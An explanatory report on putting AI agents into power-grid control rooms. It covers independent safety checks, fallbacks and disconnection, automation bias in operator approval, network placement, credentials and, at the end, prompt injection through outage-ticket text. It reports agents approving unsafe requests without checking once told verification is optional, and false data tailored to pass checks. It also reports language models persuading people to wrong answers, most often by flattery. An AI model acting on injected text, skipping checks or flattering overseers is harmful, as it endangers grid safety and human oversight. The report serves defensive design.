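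The check also has to let the independent reading overrule the others. When Xia fed the four meter readings into the state estimator, the estimator blended them with the false data. With both checks set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the check that used the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while one that compared the readings directly with the voltage limit approved 8%.

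A check that uses separate meters can still depend on the same faulty records. In some of Xia's cases, the company's records put a solar plant on the wrong one of the network's three phases, and the customer meters inherited the wrong labels. The improved check, which also tried out part of each change and measured the response, still approved 12% of the unsafe requests, down from 42%. An attacker who tailored the false data to the improved check got 20% through. The simulations covered voltage problems on a small network, so the percentages won't carry over to a transmission control room, but the cause of the failures could occur there too.

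Equipment ratings are another common source of shared errors. When Rafy made the true line ratings 20% lower than those in the model, the power-flow check accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. Errors of up to 20% in the load measurements had a smaller effect, 5.6%, because some of them canceled out. An agent that updates line ratings should therefore never be able to write to the table used to check its actions. Cassiadoro and colleagues note a different problem in North America, where companies often set operating limits with one model of the grid and monitor them with another. An investigation of the 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California found that differences between the models can produce conflicting results. A company that adds a second model for independence will need someone to work out why the two disagree.

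Some agents now compare sources without being told to. Xia had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decide on requests without an enforced check. They read the customer meters in at least 89% of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data broke the voltage limit. But when Xia added a note saying verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one. An enforced check outside the agent blocked all three requests.

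In a later test, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the check as a tool, and they used it in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, nearly all of which came from actions the check had wrongly approved. Requiring a check protects against an agent that would skip it, but doesn't prevent wrong approvals.

### When the agent or the check stops working

A check can pass, fail or be unable to run. Software that recognizes only the first two results may treat an error as a pass. If the study doesn't solve, the data is too old or the server doesn't respond, the queue should hold the agent's proposal and show the operator the reason. When Rafy's check rejects an action, it sends no command, lists the limits the action would have broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller. A held proposal should eventually expire, as it would if a request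 for approval went unanswered, because the conditions it was based on will have changed.

The hold should apply only to the agent. Operators still need their ordinary SCADA controls and another way to study the grid. In 2020, PJM, a large US grid operator, summarized a failure in which a company switched to a backup data link and an indexing error changed the apparent status of hundreds of devices outside its network. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) reports that SCADA still worked but the state estimator and contingency analysis were down, so the company asked its reliability coordinator to monitor contingencies. The company also used a simpler calculation based on how much of a lost line's flow would move to each remaining line. In the three-line example, that method would correctly put 360 MW on the last line, but only with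 live readings.

If the agent stops, the queue receives no new proposals and staff go back to their earlier methods. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, though which of these is safe depends on the task.

| Agent's task | What remains when it stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing alarms | The full alarm list | Operators read the list |
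| Proposing switching steps | Possibly a half-finished sequence | An operator completes or reverses it from a written plan |
| Updating line ratings | The last rating, even if the wind drops | A cautious fixed rating for the season |
| Adjusting power plants | The last targets, while demand keeps changing | AGC or manual dispatch |

In the last two rows, simply stopping is dangerous. If demand rises by 20 MW a minute and the plants keep their last targets, the area is 300 MW short after 15 minutes. Companies already face a version of this problem. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that AGC often suspends itself when it receives a bad value, and staff then dispatch the plants by hand until someone fixes it.

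Doing nothing can also leave an existing danger in place. Suppose one of the three lines is already out for maintenance when the flow rises to 360 MW. The agent proposes reconnecting it, but the check is down and the queue holds the proposal. The grid stays one failure away from a severe overload until an operator acts. Cassiadoro and colleagues give examples of how long operators have: thirty minutes for some voltage limits, five minutes for a severe frequency deviation, and no delay for limits that protect the wider grid. The alert about a held proposal should therefore show the underlying problem and its deadline as well as the software error.

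### Disconnecting the agent

An operator needs to be able to disconnect the agent from the control room without calling the vendor or asking a manager. The disconnect control should block the agent's account in the queue and in every other system the agent can write to, because an agent told to "stop" in its chat may misread the instruction or have other tasks running. The control should also withdraw pending proposals, including approved ones that SCADA hasn't yet carried out.

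Values the agent has already written stay in use after its account is blocked. If the agent raised a line's rating from 400 to 440 MW an hour before, dispatch software will keep using 440 MW. The disconnection procedure therefore has to restore either the last values an engineer accepted or the fallback values for each task.

Substations also have a switch that gives control to staff on site. EE Power, a trade publication, advises engineers to test that this setting blocks remote commands. The setting would block commands from the control room's operators as well as the agent, so it is a last resort for when nobody can tell where commands are coming from.

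CISA advises companies to add instructions for bypassing or replacing an AI system to their safety and incident response procedures. Operators should also practice these steps in the training simulator, with the agent failing in the middle of an emergency. After the drill, staff can send a test proposal from the blocked account to confirm that the queue refuses it.

### Whether strict checks make the agent too slow

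In most cases, the checks will account for little of the delay in acting on an agent's proposal, so they should not cancel the benefit of its speed. Rafy's check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds on the 14-bus network. Xia's comparison of meter readings took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 0.18 seconds to estimate the network's state again. Real networks are much larger, and reading the meters may take longer than the calculation, but Cassiadoro and colleagues cite work on simulations that finish a full contingency analysis within seconds. The agents in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* needed minutes for a study, and a person needs more time to review the result.

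Rejecting safe actions is a more serious problem. Xia's improved check rejected 22% of the safe requests, although all of those it rejected would have brought the voltage within 1% of the limit. Simply adding a safety margin was worse. A 0.5% margin rejected 51% of the safe requests and still approved 71% of the unsafe ones when the data was false. A company should record how many good proposals its checks reject, because operators who see too many false rejections will look for ways around the checks.

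Strict checks can do the most harm in an emergency. If the area is already down to two lines carrying 360 MW, it fails the N-1 study before anyone acts. Suppose an agent proposes raising local generation to cut the flow to 300 MW. Losing one line would then load the other to 150% of its rating instead of 180%. A check that requires full N-1 security would reject this improvement. In an emergency, the check should compare the grid before and after the action, and allow a step that reduces the worst overload without creating another. The operator's screen should still show that the grid isn't secure.

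Engineers can also do much of the checking in advance by studying a set of emergency actions under many conditions and recording when each one is safe. During an emergency, the software then only has to confirm that the present conditions match. When even that would take too long, as with a short circuit, a protective relay should respond instead.

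## What human approval catches and what it misses

Software checks can stop a proposal that would overload a line, but they don't include what a crew has just told the operator by phone, such as that it is at a different substation. Companies rely on the operator to know such things, and the operator's approval is often the last step before equipment moves. In experiments, though, people regularly accept a machine's advice even when they could see the evidence against it with one mouse click.

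The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Complacency is a related failure to monitor or cross-check an automated system because it usually works. Together they produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the tool didn't report it, as when an alarm summary leaves out an overload. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a proposal to open the wrong breaker.

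### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave engineering students a task similar to control-room work. The students supervised a simulated life-support system with a tool that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. They had trained for four hours to find faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the tool could fail. The tool handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last one. After the misdiagnosis, 74% of the 23 participants ordered the wrong repair.

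Most of the people who followed the advice and ordered the wrong repair had not looked at all the readings that would have exposed the mistake. But about one in five had, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as looking without seeing. An operator can therefore approve a wrong action even when the approval screen shows the right data.

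The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely. Manzey and colleagues cite another study with a similar task, in which 21% did so. They also describe an experiment in which a tool advised pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with correct advice than with none, but wrong advice left them worse off than having no tool. The harm was greater when the tool recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

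Language models can also talk people into wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. One version always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable model still persuaded them 48% of the time, and they trusted the reliable model no more than the unreliable one.

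Operators often don't find out whether a proposal they approved was right. Many of their actions guard against a failure that then doesn't happen, so the grid can run normally after a wrong proposal as well as a right one. A company can provide some of this feedback by having an engineer recheck a sample of approved proposals the next day and tell the operators which were wrong.

### Students, pilots and grid operators

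Most of these participants were students with little at stake, so the results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about. All four that detected no bias tested specialists on work that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did detect bias in such specialists found a much weaker effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training may be the reason.

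The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and bias affect experts as well as novices. It finds that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as control room operators can during a storm. Evidence on time pressure alone is less consistent, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

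The pilots could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted the tool, and many still followed the tool. Grid operators see the grid only through instruments, often the same ones the agent reads, so even an attentive operator may have no evidence against a wrong proposal.

Researchers disagree about whether the laboratory results apply to experienced control-room staff. A meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with professional operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that this was not a proper test, because the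 simulated failure was a stuck valve in the plant and the tool advising the operators kept working. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators.

Tests with grid operators are few and small. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. All eight senior operators who use it took part, and all could complete the tasks, some with help. The test included no bad advice, so it can't show whether they would have noticed any.

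In a US experiment, an operator trusted the tool too little. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a tool that recommended fixes for N-1 violations on a single experienced engineer. He often ignored it and did no better with it than without it. The tool identified equipment by bus number, while operators use substation names, and some of its recommendations went against normal practice. One participant is too few to establish an error rate, but an operator who rejects every recommendation also loses the good ones, so he is no safer a check than one who accepts them all.

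### The blackout of August 2003

The most costly omission error in a North American control room involved ordinary alarm software. Shortly after 14:14 on August 14, 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators' screens did not show the failure, so the absence of new alarms made the grid look normal.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped, although each was carrying less than its rating. Callers from neighboring companies reported trouble that didn't match what FirstEnergy's operators saw, and the operators were slow to believe them. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. At the regional reliability coordinator, the state estimator was not working for much of the afternoon, so nobody there gave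 FirstEnergy a clear diagnosis either. Just before 16:06, another major line tripped. The failure then spread within minutes through the northeastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

In its final report, published in April 2004, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed FirstEnergy for understanding its own system poorly and failing to trim trees, its operators for not recognizing that conditions were deteriorating, and the reliability coordinators for providing inadequate support. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had the authority to do this but didn't know they needed to.

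An agent that summarizes alarms could fail in the same way, and a language model could make the failure harder to notice by writing a fluent summary of old data. The display should therefore show when the agent last received new data and when it last finished a run, and a separate program should raise an alarm if either time gets too old. Operators also need a rule to check the raw measurements before dismissing an outside report, such as a neighboring company's call about a tripped line that the agent hasn't mentioned.

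### When the queue is longer than the shift

Even an operator who does not overtrust an agent can lack the time to check its recommendations. Suppose the agent sends 30 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, so that checking an hour's recommendations would take 90 minutes. An operator who can spare 20 minutes an hour can check only six, and may approve the other 24 unread to avoid a backlog.

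Let R be the number of recommendations an hour, k the number the operator checks, w the share that are wrong and d the share of errors that a check catches. The number of wrong items approved each hour is

w · (R − k · d)

If 2% of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors, the operator approves 0.02 × (30 − 5.4), or about 0.49, wrong recommendations an hour, which is about six over a 12-hour shift. The same formula can be used to find which improvements would help most.

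| Change | Wrong items approved in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Each check catches every error | 5.8 |
| Ranking puts half of the wrong items among the six that get checked | 4.0 |
| The agent sends only six recommendations an hour | 0.14 |
| The agent sends only six, but a check catches just 26% of errors | 1.1 |

More careful checking makes almost no difference when the queue is five times longer than the operator can check, but it matters a great deal once the operator can check everything. The 26% in the last row is the share of students who caught the false diagnosis in the life-support experiment.

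These figures are illustrative, and pre-execution checks would stop some of the wrong proposals. An operator could also let the 24 unread proposals expire, which would block the errors among them but lose more than 23 good proposals an hour. In a storm, the operator would have less than 20 minutes an hour for checking. Kroposki says operators most need assistance in emergencies, which is also when they are least able to check it.

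### Designing the approval

The company should limit the agent to the number of proposals the shift can check. In this example, the limit is 20 divided by 3, rounded down to six an hour. The agent can merge proposals that solve the same problem and hold back those that could wait until a quieter shift, provided the operator can still open the full list. The company should rank proposals by how serious an error would be and how much time is left to act. Putting the agent's least confident proposals first would leave its most confident mistakes at the bottom, where operators are least likely to check them.

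Each proposal needs a reason and a source that the operator can open at once, such as the meter reading or study result behind it. Operators are also more likely to approve a proposal if rejecting it means filling in a form while approving it takes one click. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

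Some designs have the operator assess the situation before seeing the agent's answer. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, sketch such a design for real-time work at TenneT. The operator identifies the problem, tells the AI which region to consider and sets a time limit of under five minutes. The AI then searches for options within those limits. TenneT has not yet shown that this catches more errors, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, every participant committed to an answer before the conversation, and the model that was always wrong still persuaded many of them to abandon it.

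A better-supported variant gives people part of the problem without the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's two leading answers to difficult questions adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who answered sub-questions without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same overreliance. For a switching proposal, the software could ask the operator which lines would supply the substation after the breaker opens, then compare the answer with the agent's study. This takes time, so it suits planned work and high-consequence actions better than fast-moving emergencies.

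When two people check the most dangerous actions, the second should see the data but not the first person's decision. If each had a 74% chance of following a wrong diagnosis, as in the life-support experiment, and they judged independently, both would follow it about 55% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, both would follow it 1% of the time. A second approval therefore helps much less when each person is likely to miss the error, and even less if the second person relies on the first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

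### Training with an agent that fails

Warning people that a tool might fail has little effect. All the students in the life-support experiment knew this, but half had also experienced two missed alarms during practice. When the tool missed its first fault in the test, 18% of this group overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. By the second missed fault, the gap had nearly closed (18% and 22%), presumably because the warned group had now seen a failure too. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) also found that a failure affects people more than a run of good performance.

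However, students who had seen missed alarms were no better at catching the false diagnosis, and in an earlier study, practice with false diagnoses did not make people more alert for missed alarms. Training should therefore include each kind of error the agent can make. For an agent that summarizes alarms and proposes switching, that means at least a missing alarm, a wrong breaker and a proposal based on old data.

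The company can also plant errors in the training simulator to measure d, the share of errors that its own operators catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If operators catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The company should use the lower end when it decides how many proposals to give them to review.

Operators also need to practice without the agent, because skills fade when software does the work. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues with 56 engineering students, one version of a tool carried out an entire repair after a single confirmation, much like one-click approval of a switching sequence. Those who used it had trouble when they had to return to manual control. An older study found the opposite for a tool that acted unless the user vetoed it. Its users checked the tool's diagnoses for longer than a comparison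 group did and coped better when it failed. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, so the result doesn't show that veto is safer than approval.

Taking over from a failing system can be slow even for people who know the process. In *Shadow operator* (2023), two operators of a simulated air-separation plant took at least 114 seconds to step in after an algorithm made wrong decisions, partly because the effects took a while to show. The operator with special training stepped in earlier and scored higher. Two people are too few to prove that the training caused the difference, and none of these studies establishes how often a grid operator should practice. Certification covers an operator's general competence, not recent practice at working without a particular agent.

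### When explanations increase misplaced trust

An agent's reason for a proposal helps if the operator can quickly test it against something the agent didn't write. For example, "Line 7 would reach 112% after the transformer trips" is easy to check if it links to the study. A paragraph on why the proposal reflects sound operating practice may be convincing even though it is hard to check.

Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer. Being right gave the models little advantage, and they succeeded most often when they flattered the participant. An approval screen should therefore present the agent's reasons in a fixed format, without praise or an open-ended chat in which the agent can argue for approval. If operators need to ask questions, the answers should point them to the data.

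*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly change how much people trusted it, while they trusted a conventional planner that got more plans right much more. A poor explanation may do no harm if the user can see whether the plan works, but a grid operator may not be able to see that until a line trips.

Showing the case against a proposal may reduce the risk. GridOptions presents several options with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) says this helps against both too much and too little trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that argues for a different answer when the user's trust is high and supports its own answer when trust is low. But if several options are based on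 the same wrong breaker position, they will all be wrong, and offering a choice between them may make the operator more confident than a single proposal would.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

Supervisors can use the approval log to find out that human review is failing before an accident happens. Any warning sign in the log could have an innocent explanation, so a supervisor should treat it as a reason to observe a shift. Supervisors should also avoid targets that operators could meet just by waiting longer before they click.

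| Sign | Why it is worrying | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals take 10 seconds when a check takes three minutes | Nobody has time to read the evidence | The operator studied the problem before opening the proposal |
| Operators reject far fewer proposals than engineers later find to be wrong | Errors are getting through | The engineers had data that arrived later |
| Operators never edit a proposal | They may be accepting it as a package | The task leaves nothing to adjust |
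| Operators approve without opening the source | They are relying on the agent's summary | The same reading is on another screen |

The last sign has the best experimental support. Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who missed it had looked at 49%. The second group began skipping readings while the tool was still right, so a company could detect this habit before the agent makes a serious mistake.

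A high approval rate means little unless the agent's error rate is also known. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, describes a grid agent whose recommendations operators accept 70% to 85% of the time, with decision times down by 40% to 65%. Those figures could come from a good agent with careful operators or a mediocre agent with hurried ones. In the queue example, an operator who reads only six proposals an hour and approves the rest unread would reject about 0.4% of all proposals, even though 2% are wrong.

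### Do people with an agent do better than either alone?

The case for human approval assumes that people and AI make different mistakes and can correct each other's. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) supports this assumption in social science. Human checks at set stages sharply reduced critical failures in AI-assisted studies and helped most with unfamiliar data, where the language model was weakest. But a substantial share of the checked studies still had serious weaknesses, even though researchers have days to examine a study.

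In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it when people alone outperformed the AI.

Simple arithmetic suggests why the gain is hard to get. Suppose an operator decides correctly 80% of the time without help, 95% of the time when the agent's advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the advice is right with probability p, the operator with the agent is correct with probability

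0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

The operator and agent together outperform either one alone only when the agent is right between about 73% and 89% of the time. Below that range the operator does better alone, and above it the agent does. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, the pair would be right about 94% of the time, because the operator would overrule more good advice than bad.

The calculation counts every mistake equally, but mistakes on the grid differ enormously in severity, so it doesn't show that a very accurate agent should act alone. Rejecting a good proposal usually wastes some money or a few minutes, while approving a bad one could kill a line worker. An operator who stops 40% of the bad proposals may be worth having even if they also reject 5% of the good ones.

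A company can test whether operator approval improves safety by running the same simulator scenarios with the operators alone, the agent alone and the two together, including cases in which the agent is wrong. The European research project AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic, with protocols for testing operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. When comparing the results, the company should weight each error by its consequences. If operators approve dangerous actions that they would not have taken alone, the company should return the agent to the display level or remove that task from it.

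## Limiting what the agent can reach and who can influence it

Operators and software checks review only the proposals that an agent sends through the queue. They offer no protection if the agent can reach the equipment another way, or if an intruder takes over the agent's account. A company therefore also has to decide where on its network the agent runs, what the agent's accounts can read and change, and whose text the agent reads.

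### Attacks on power companies since 2015

In December 2015, intruders cut power to customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies by opening breakers through the companies' own control software. TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage* reports that the outage affected around 230,000 people and lasted a couple of hours. Substation equipment carries out any valid command, so the intruders could have used any account able to issue commands, including an AI agent's, as effectively as an operator's.

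Intruders who use a company's own tools are hard to notice because their actions look like normal operation. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published in April with four other US agencies and departments, lists operators' interface software among the tools that intruders abuse. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the company's network, and engineers plan as if an intruder is already inside.

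The best-documented recent attack hit Poland on 29 December 2025. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, distribution companies lost contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating, and losing all 30 would not have destabilized the Polish grid. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed another attack that month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. A steam turbine shut down, but operators kept the heat on.

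The UK and the European Union blamed Russia's Federal Security Service in July for the attack on Poland's power grid, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). The security company Dragos had earlier attributed it to a different Russian group, Electrum, with medium confidence. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) quotes Dragos as saying that Electrum has manually used operators' interfaces in past operations, as in Ukraine.

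Other attacks in 2026 affected smaller or less clearly identified targets. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted industrial controllers in several US sectors and manipulated the data on operators' screens. Its July update added Siemens and Schneider Electric to the list of targeted manufacturers. Utility Dive notes that grid companies also use such controllers and that NERC said it was monitoring the grid. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that a small generator in Britain was offline for four days in July. A minister confirmed a cyber incident, but the link to Iran comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources.

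These reports describe attacks on controllers, remote-access equipment and ordinary accounts, not on AI agents. But attackers now use agents themselves. In an alert of November 30, 2026, CISA said it had responded to numerous such incidents, some at critical infrastructure organizations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA found that the attackers used the same techniques as before, but faster and against more targets. Attackers will therefore probably find a company's badly protected agent account sooner.

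### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The model originated in manufacturing, so it fits a grid control center only approximately.

| Level | Grid examples |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Breakers, instrument transformers |
| 1: local controllers | RTUs, protective relays |
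| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens |
| 3: wider operations | EMS, database of past measurements |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, maintenance records, contractors' documents |

Levels 0 to 3 make up operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Companies often place a buffer network called a "demilitarized zone" between levels 3 and 4 so the two sides can exchange data without connecting directly.

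Measurements travel up through the levels and commands travel down, so an agent that only needs measurements can use a one-way connection. CISA's guidance on AI recommends pushing data out of the control network to the AI system, which then needs no standing access to that network. A data diode enforces the one-way flow in hardware. It has only a transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the other, so no software error or stolen password can reverse the flow.

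Equipment may be less well separated than its level on a diagram suggests. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers came in through a private mobile network that the company's equipment shared with other devices. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other, and CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland. Polish distribution companies typically connect to wind and solar farms through a simple serial link. This precaution probably helped because, according to CERT Polska, it makes an intruder at a farm less likely to reach the distribution company's own network.

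### Three places to run an agent

| Placement | Main benefit | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Business network, with a one-way data feed | Nobody can send a command back through the feed | Intruders often reach the business network first |
| The utility's own servers in the control network | Live data, even when outside connections fail | A hijacked agent is already close to the control systems |
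| A vendor's cloud | Powerful models and little hardware to maintain | The utility depends on the vendor's security and an outside connection |

If the agent runs on the business network and receives data from the control network through a one-way feed, an intruder who takes it over can't use it to operate a breaker directly, though the agent can still mislead an operator who reads its advice on a separate screen. The agent can read email and maintenance records without anyone bringing them into the control network. But it can't request a missing reading, so engineers must decide in advance which data to export.

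A one-way feed suits the offline and display levels. At the "propose" level, the agent's output has to return to a queue in the control network, and building a return path means the connection is no longer one-way. The safest return path is a person who retypes the proposal. A faster one is a gateway that accepts only a single fixed form, such as a suggested switching step with a device name and a time.

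An agent on a server inside the control network can use fresh data and keep working when a storm cuts the company's internet connection. SEA-IT's local AI model shows that this is possible, although a company may have to accept a smaller model than a cloud vendor offers. The danger is that the agent may also be able to reach neighboring equipment. According to CISA's zero trust guidance, most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, so a device may accept commands from any computer that can reach it. The agent's server should therefore have its own segment of the network, with no route to the RTUs or to SCADA's command interface, and should read from a copy of the data. CISA recommends using a staging server in the buffer network to download security software updates and pass them inward. Model updates could arrive the same way.

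A vendor's cloud suits work that can wait, such as the planning studies Duke Energy does with AWS agents, but not advice that operators need during a storm, when the connection may fail. Using it also sends sensitive data off the premises. Network diagrams and switching sequences stay useful to an attacker for years, and measurements that normally go out of date within minutes can persist in a model trained on them. CISA advises companies to find out where the vendor keeps their data, who can see it, whether the vendor trains models on it, and whether the product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. A foreign vendor may also have to follow its own government's orders. NERC's access rules and FERC's view of cloud services, covered in "What North American reliability rules require", may limit the choice further.

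Some products run the agent on the utility's servers but send every request to a language model in the vendor's cloud. Each request then carries grid data out of the utility's network, and the model's reply determines what the agent does next. A buyer can check for this by cutting the test server's internet connection and seeing whether the agent still works.

The one-way feed is the best starting point for most control-room tasks because its main protection doesn't depend on the agent or the agent's vendor. A company that needs proposals based on live data has a reason to use its own servers in the control network, if it can maintain the separation around them.

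### Accounts and permissions

Each agent needs its own identity, and an agent with two tasks should have one for each. If one account both summarizes alarms and drafts switching orders, it needs the permissions for both, and a mistake in summarizing could end up in the switching queue. CISA's zero trust guidance advises against connecting the login systems of the business and control networks, because intruders can use shared credentials to move between them. An agent that works in both networks should have a separate account in each.

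An agent that is allowed to read data shouldn't automatically be allowed to write it. CISA describes setting read and write permissions separately for individual data points in controllers. A company can do something similar in its queues and databases, and should also separate permission to add entries from permission to change them. An agent that can change existing entries might alter a proposal after the operator has read it.

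Permissions for an agent that drafts switching orders might look like this:

| Data | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and network model | Yes, from a copy | No |
| Outage requests | Yes | No |
| Suggested switching orders | Yes | Add new entries only |
| Approved switching orders | Yes | No |
| Approval records and check settings | No | No |
| SCADA commands | No | No |

Many older control systems can't enforce permissions this precise, and their operators may share one account. The company then has to place a gateway in front of the old system and enforce the agent's permissions there. CISA accepts that some control rooms use shared accounts, and it insists that operators keep a way in during emergencies, including "break-glass" accounts that bypass the normal limits. An agent should never have access to shared or break-glass accounts. CISA also recommends a second form of authentication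 for changes to a critical system's control logic. If this requires someone to be physically at the equipment, the agent can't make the change without a person's help.

Credentials, the passwords or digital keys that prove an identity, should expire quickly. A thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime, which is six months for a key that lasts a year and 30 minutes for one that lasts an hour. Even an hour may be too long, since MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. The key should therefore work only from the agent's server. Neither precaution helps if the intruder controls that server, because the server will keep receiving new keys.

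Because the agent's keys expire quickly, the agent stops if the system that issues them fails. The company can accept this because it already has a fallback for each of the agent's tasks, but it shouldn't apply quick expiry to operators' emergency access.

### Revocation and logs

Blocking the agent's account in the queue doesn't cancel every key it holds. Only the organization that issued a key can revoke it, and that may be a weather service, a cloud provider or a neighboring utility. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, describes how the coding service OpenCode exposed some of its users' keys to outside AI providers. Users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night. A utility should keep a list of every credential each agent can use and who can revoke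 it, then measure how long it takes to revoke them all.

BeyondTrust sells products for managing such credentials, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but the Polish attack supports its emphasis on accounts. At the wind and solar farms, CERT Polska found remote-access accounts without a second form of authentication and equipment still using factory passwords.

Investigators also couldn't recover complete logs from any of the remote-access devices there, because the attackers had reset all the devices. The agent's server should therefore send its logs elsewhere as soon as it writes them. CISA's zero trust guidance recommends sending logs out of the control network over a connection that nobody can use to control systems inside the network. The agent should be able to add records but not read, change or delete them.

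A voluntary guide from October 2026 adds requirements specific to agents. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. According to Lebanon24, it calls for tamper-resistant logs with reliable timestamps, monitoring tools that the agent can't reach, and a record of the actions that software refused. In a control room, a sudden rise in refused attempts to use SCADA's command interface could be the first sign of a hijacked agent. BeyondTrust's research also found that coding agents ran about ten commands for each user request, so the log should record the operator's request separately from the agent's actions.

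### When an agent takes data for an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. Ordinary software that loads an outage request treats the notes field as data, whatever it contains. An agent reads those notes alongside the company's instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell which text to obey. Security engineers call deliberate exploitation of this weakness prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the security risks specific to AI.

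The same thing can happen by accident when an agent follows text that wasn't written for it. Suppose a technician testing a transformer alarm years ago labeled it "TEST, IGNORE" and never changed it back. The operators know the label is out of date, but an agent may follow it and leave a real alarm out of its summary. Or suppose a planner writes "disregard the previous request" in an outage ticket, meaning the crew's own earlier ticket, and the agent drops a different company's request.

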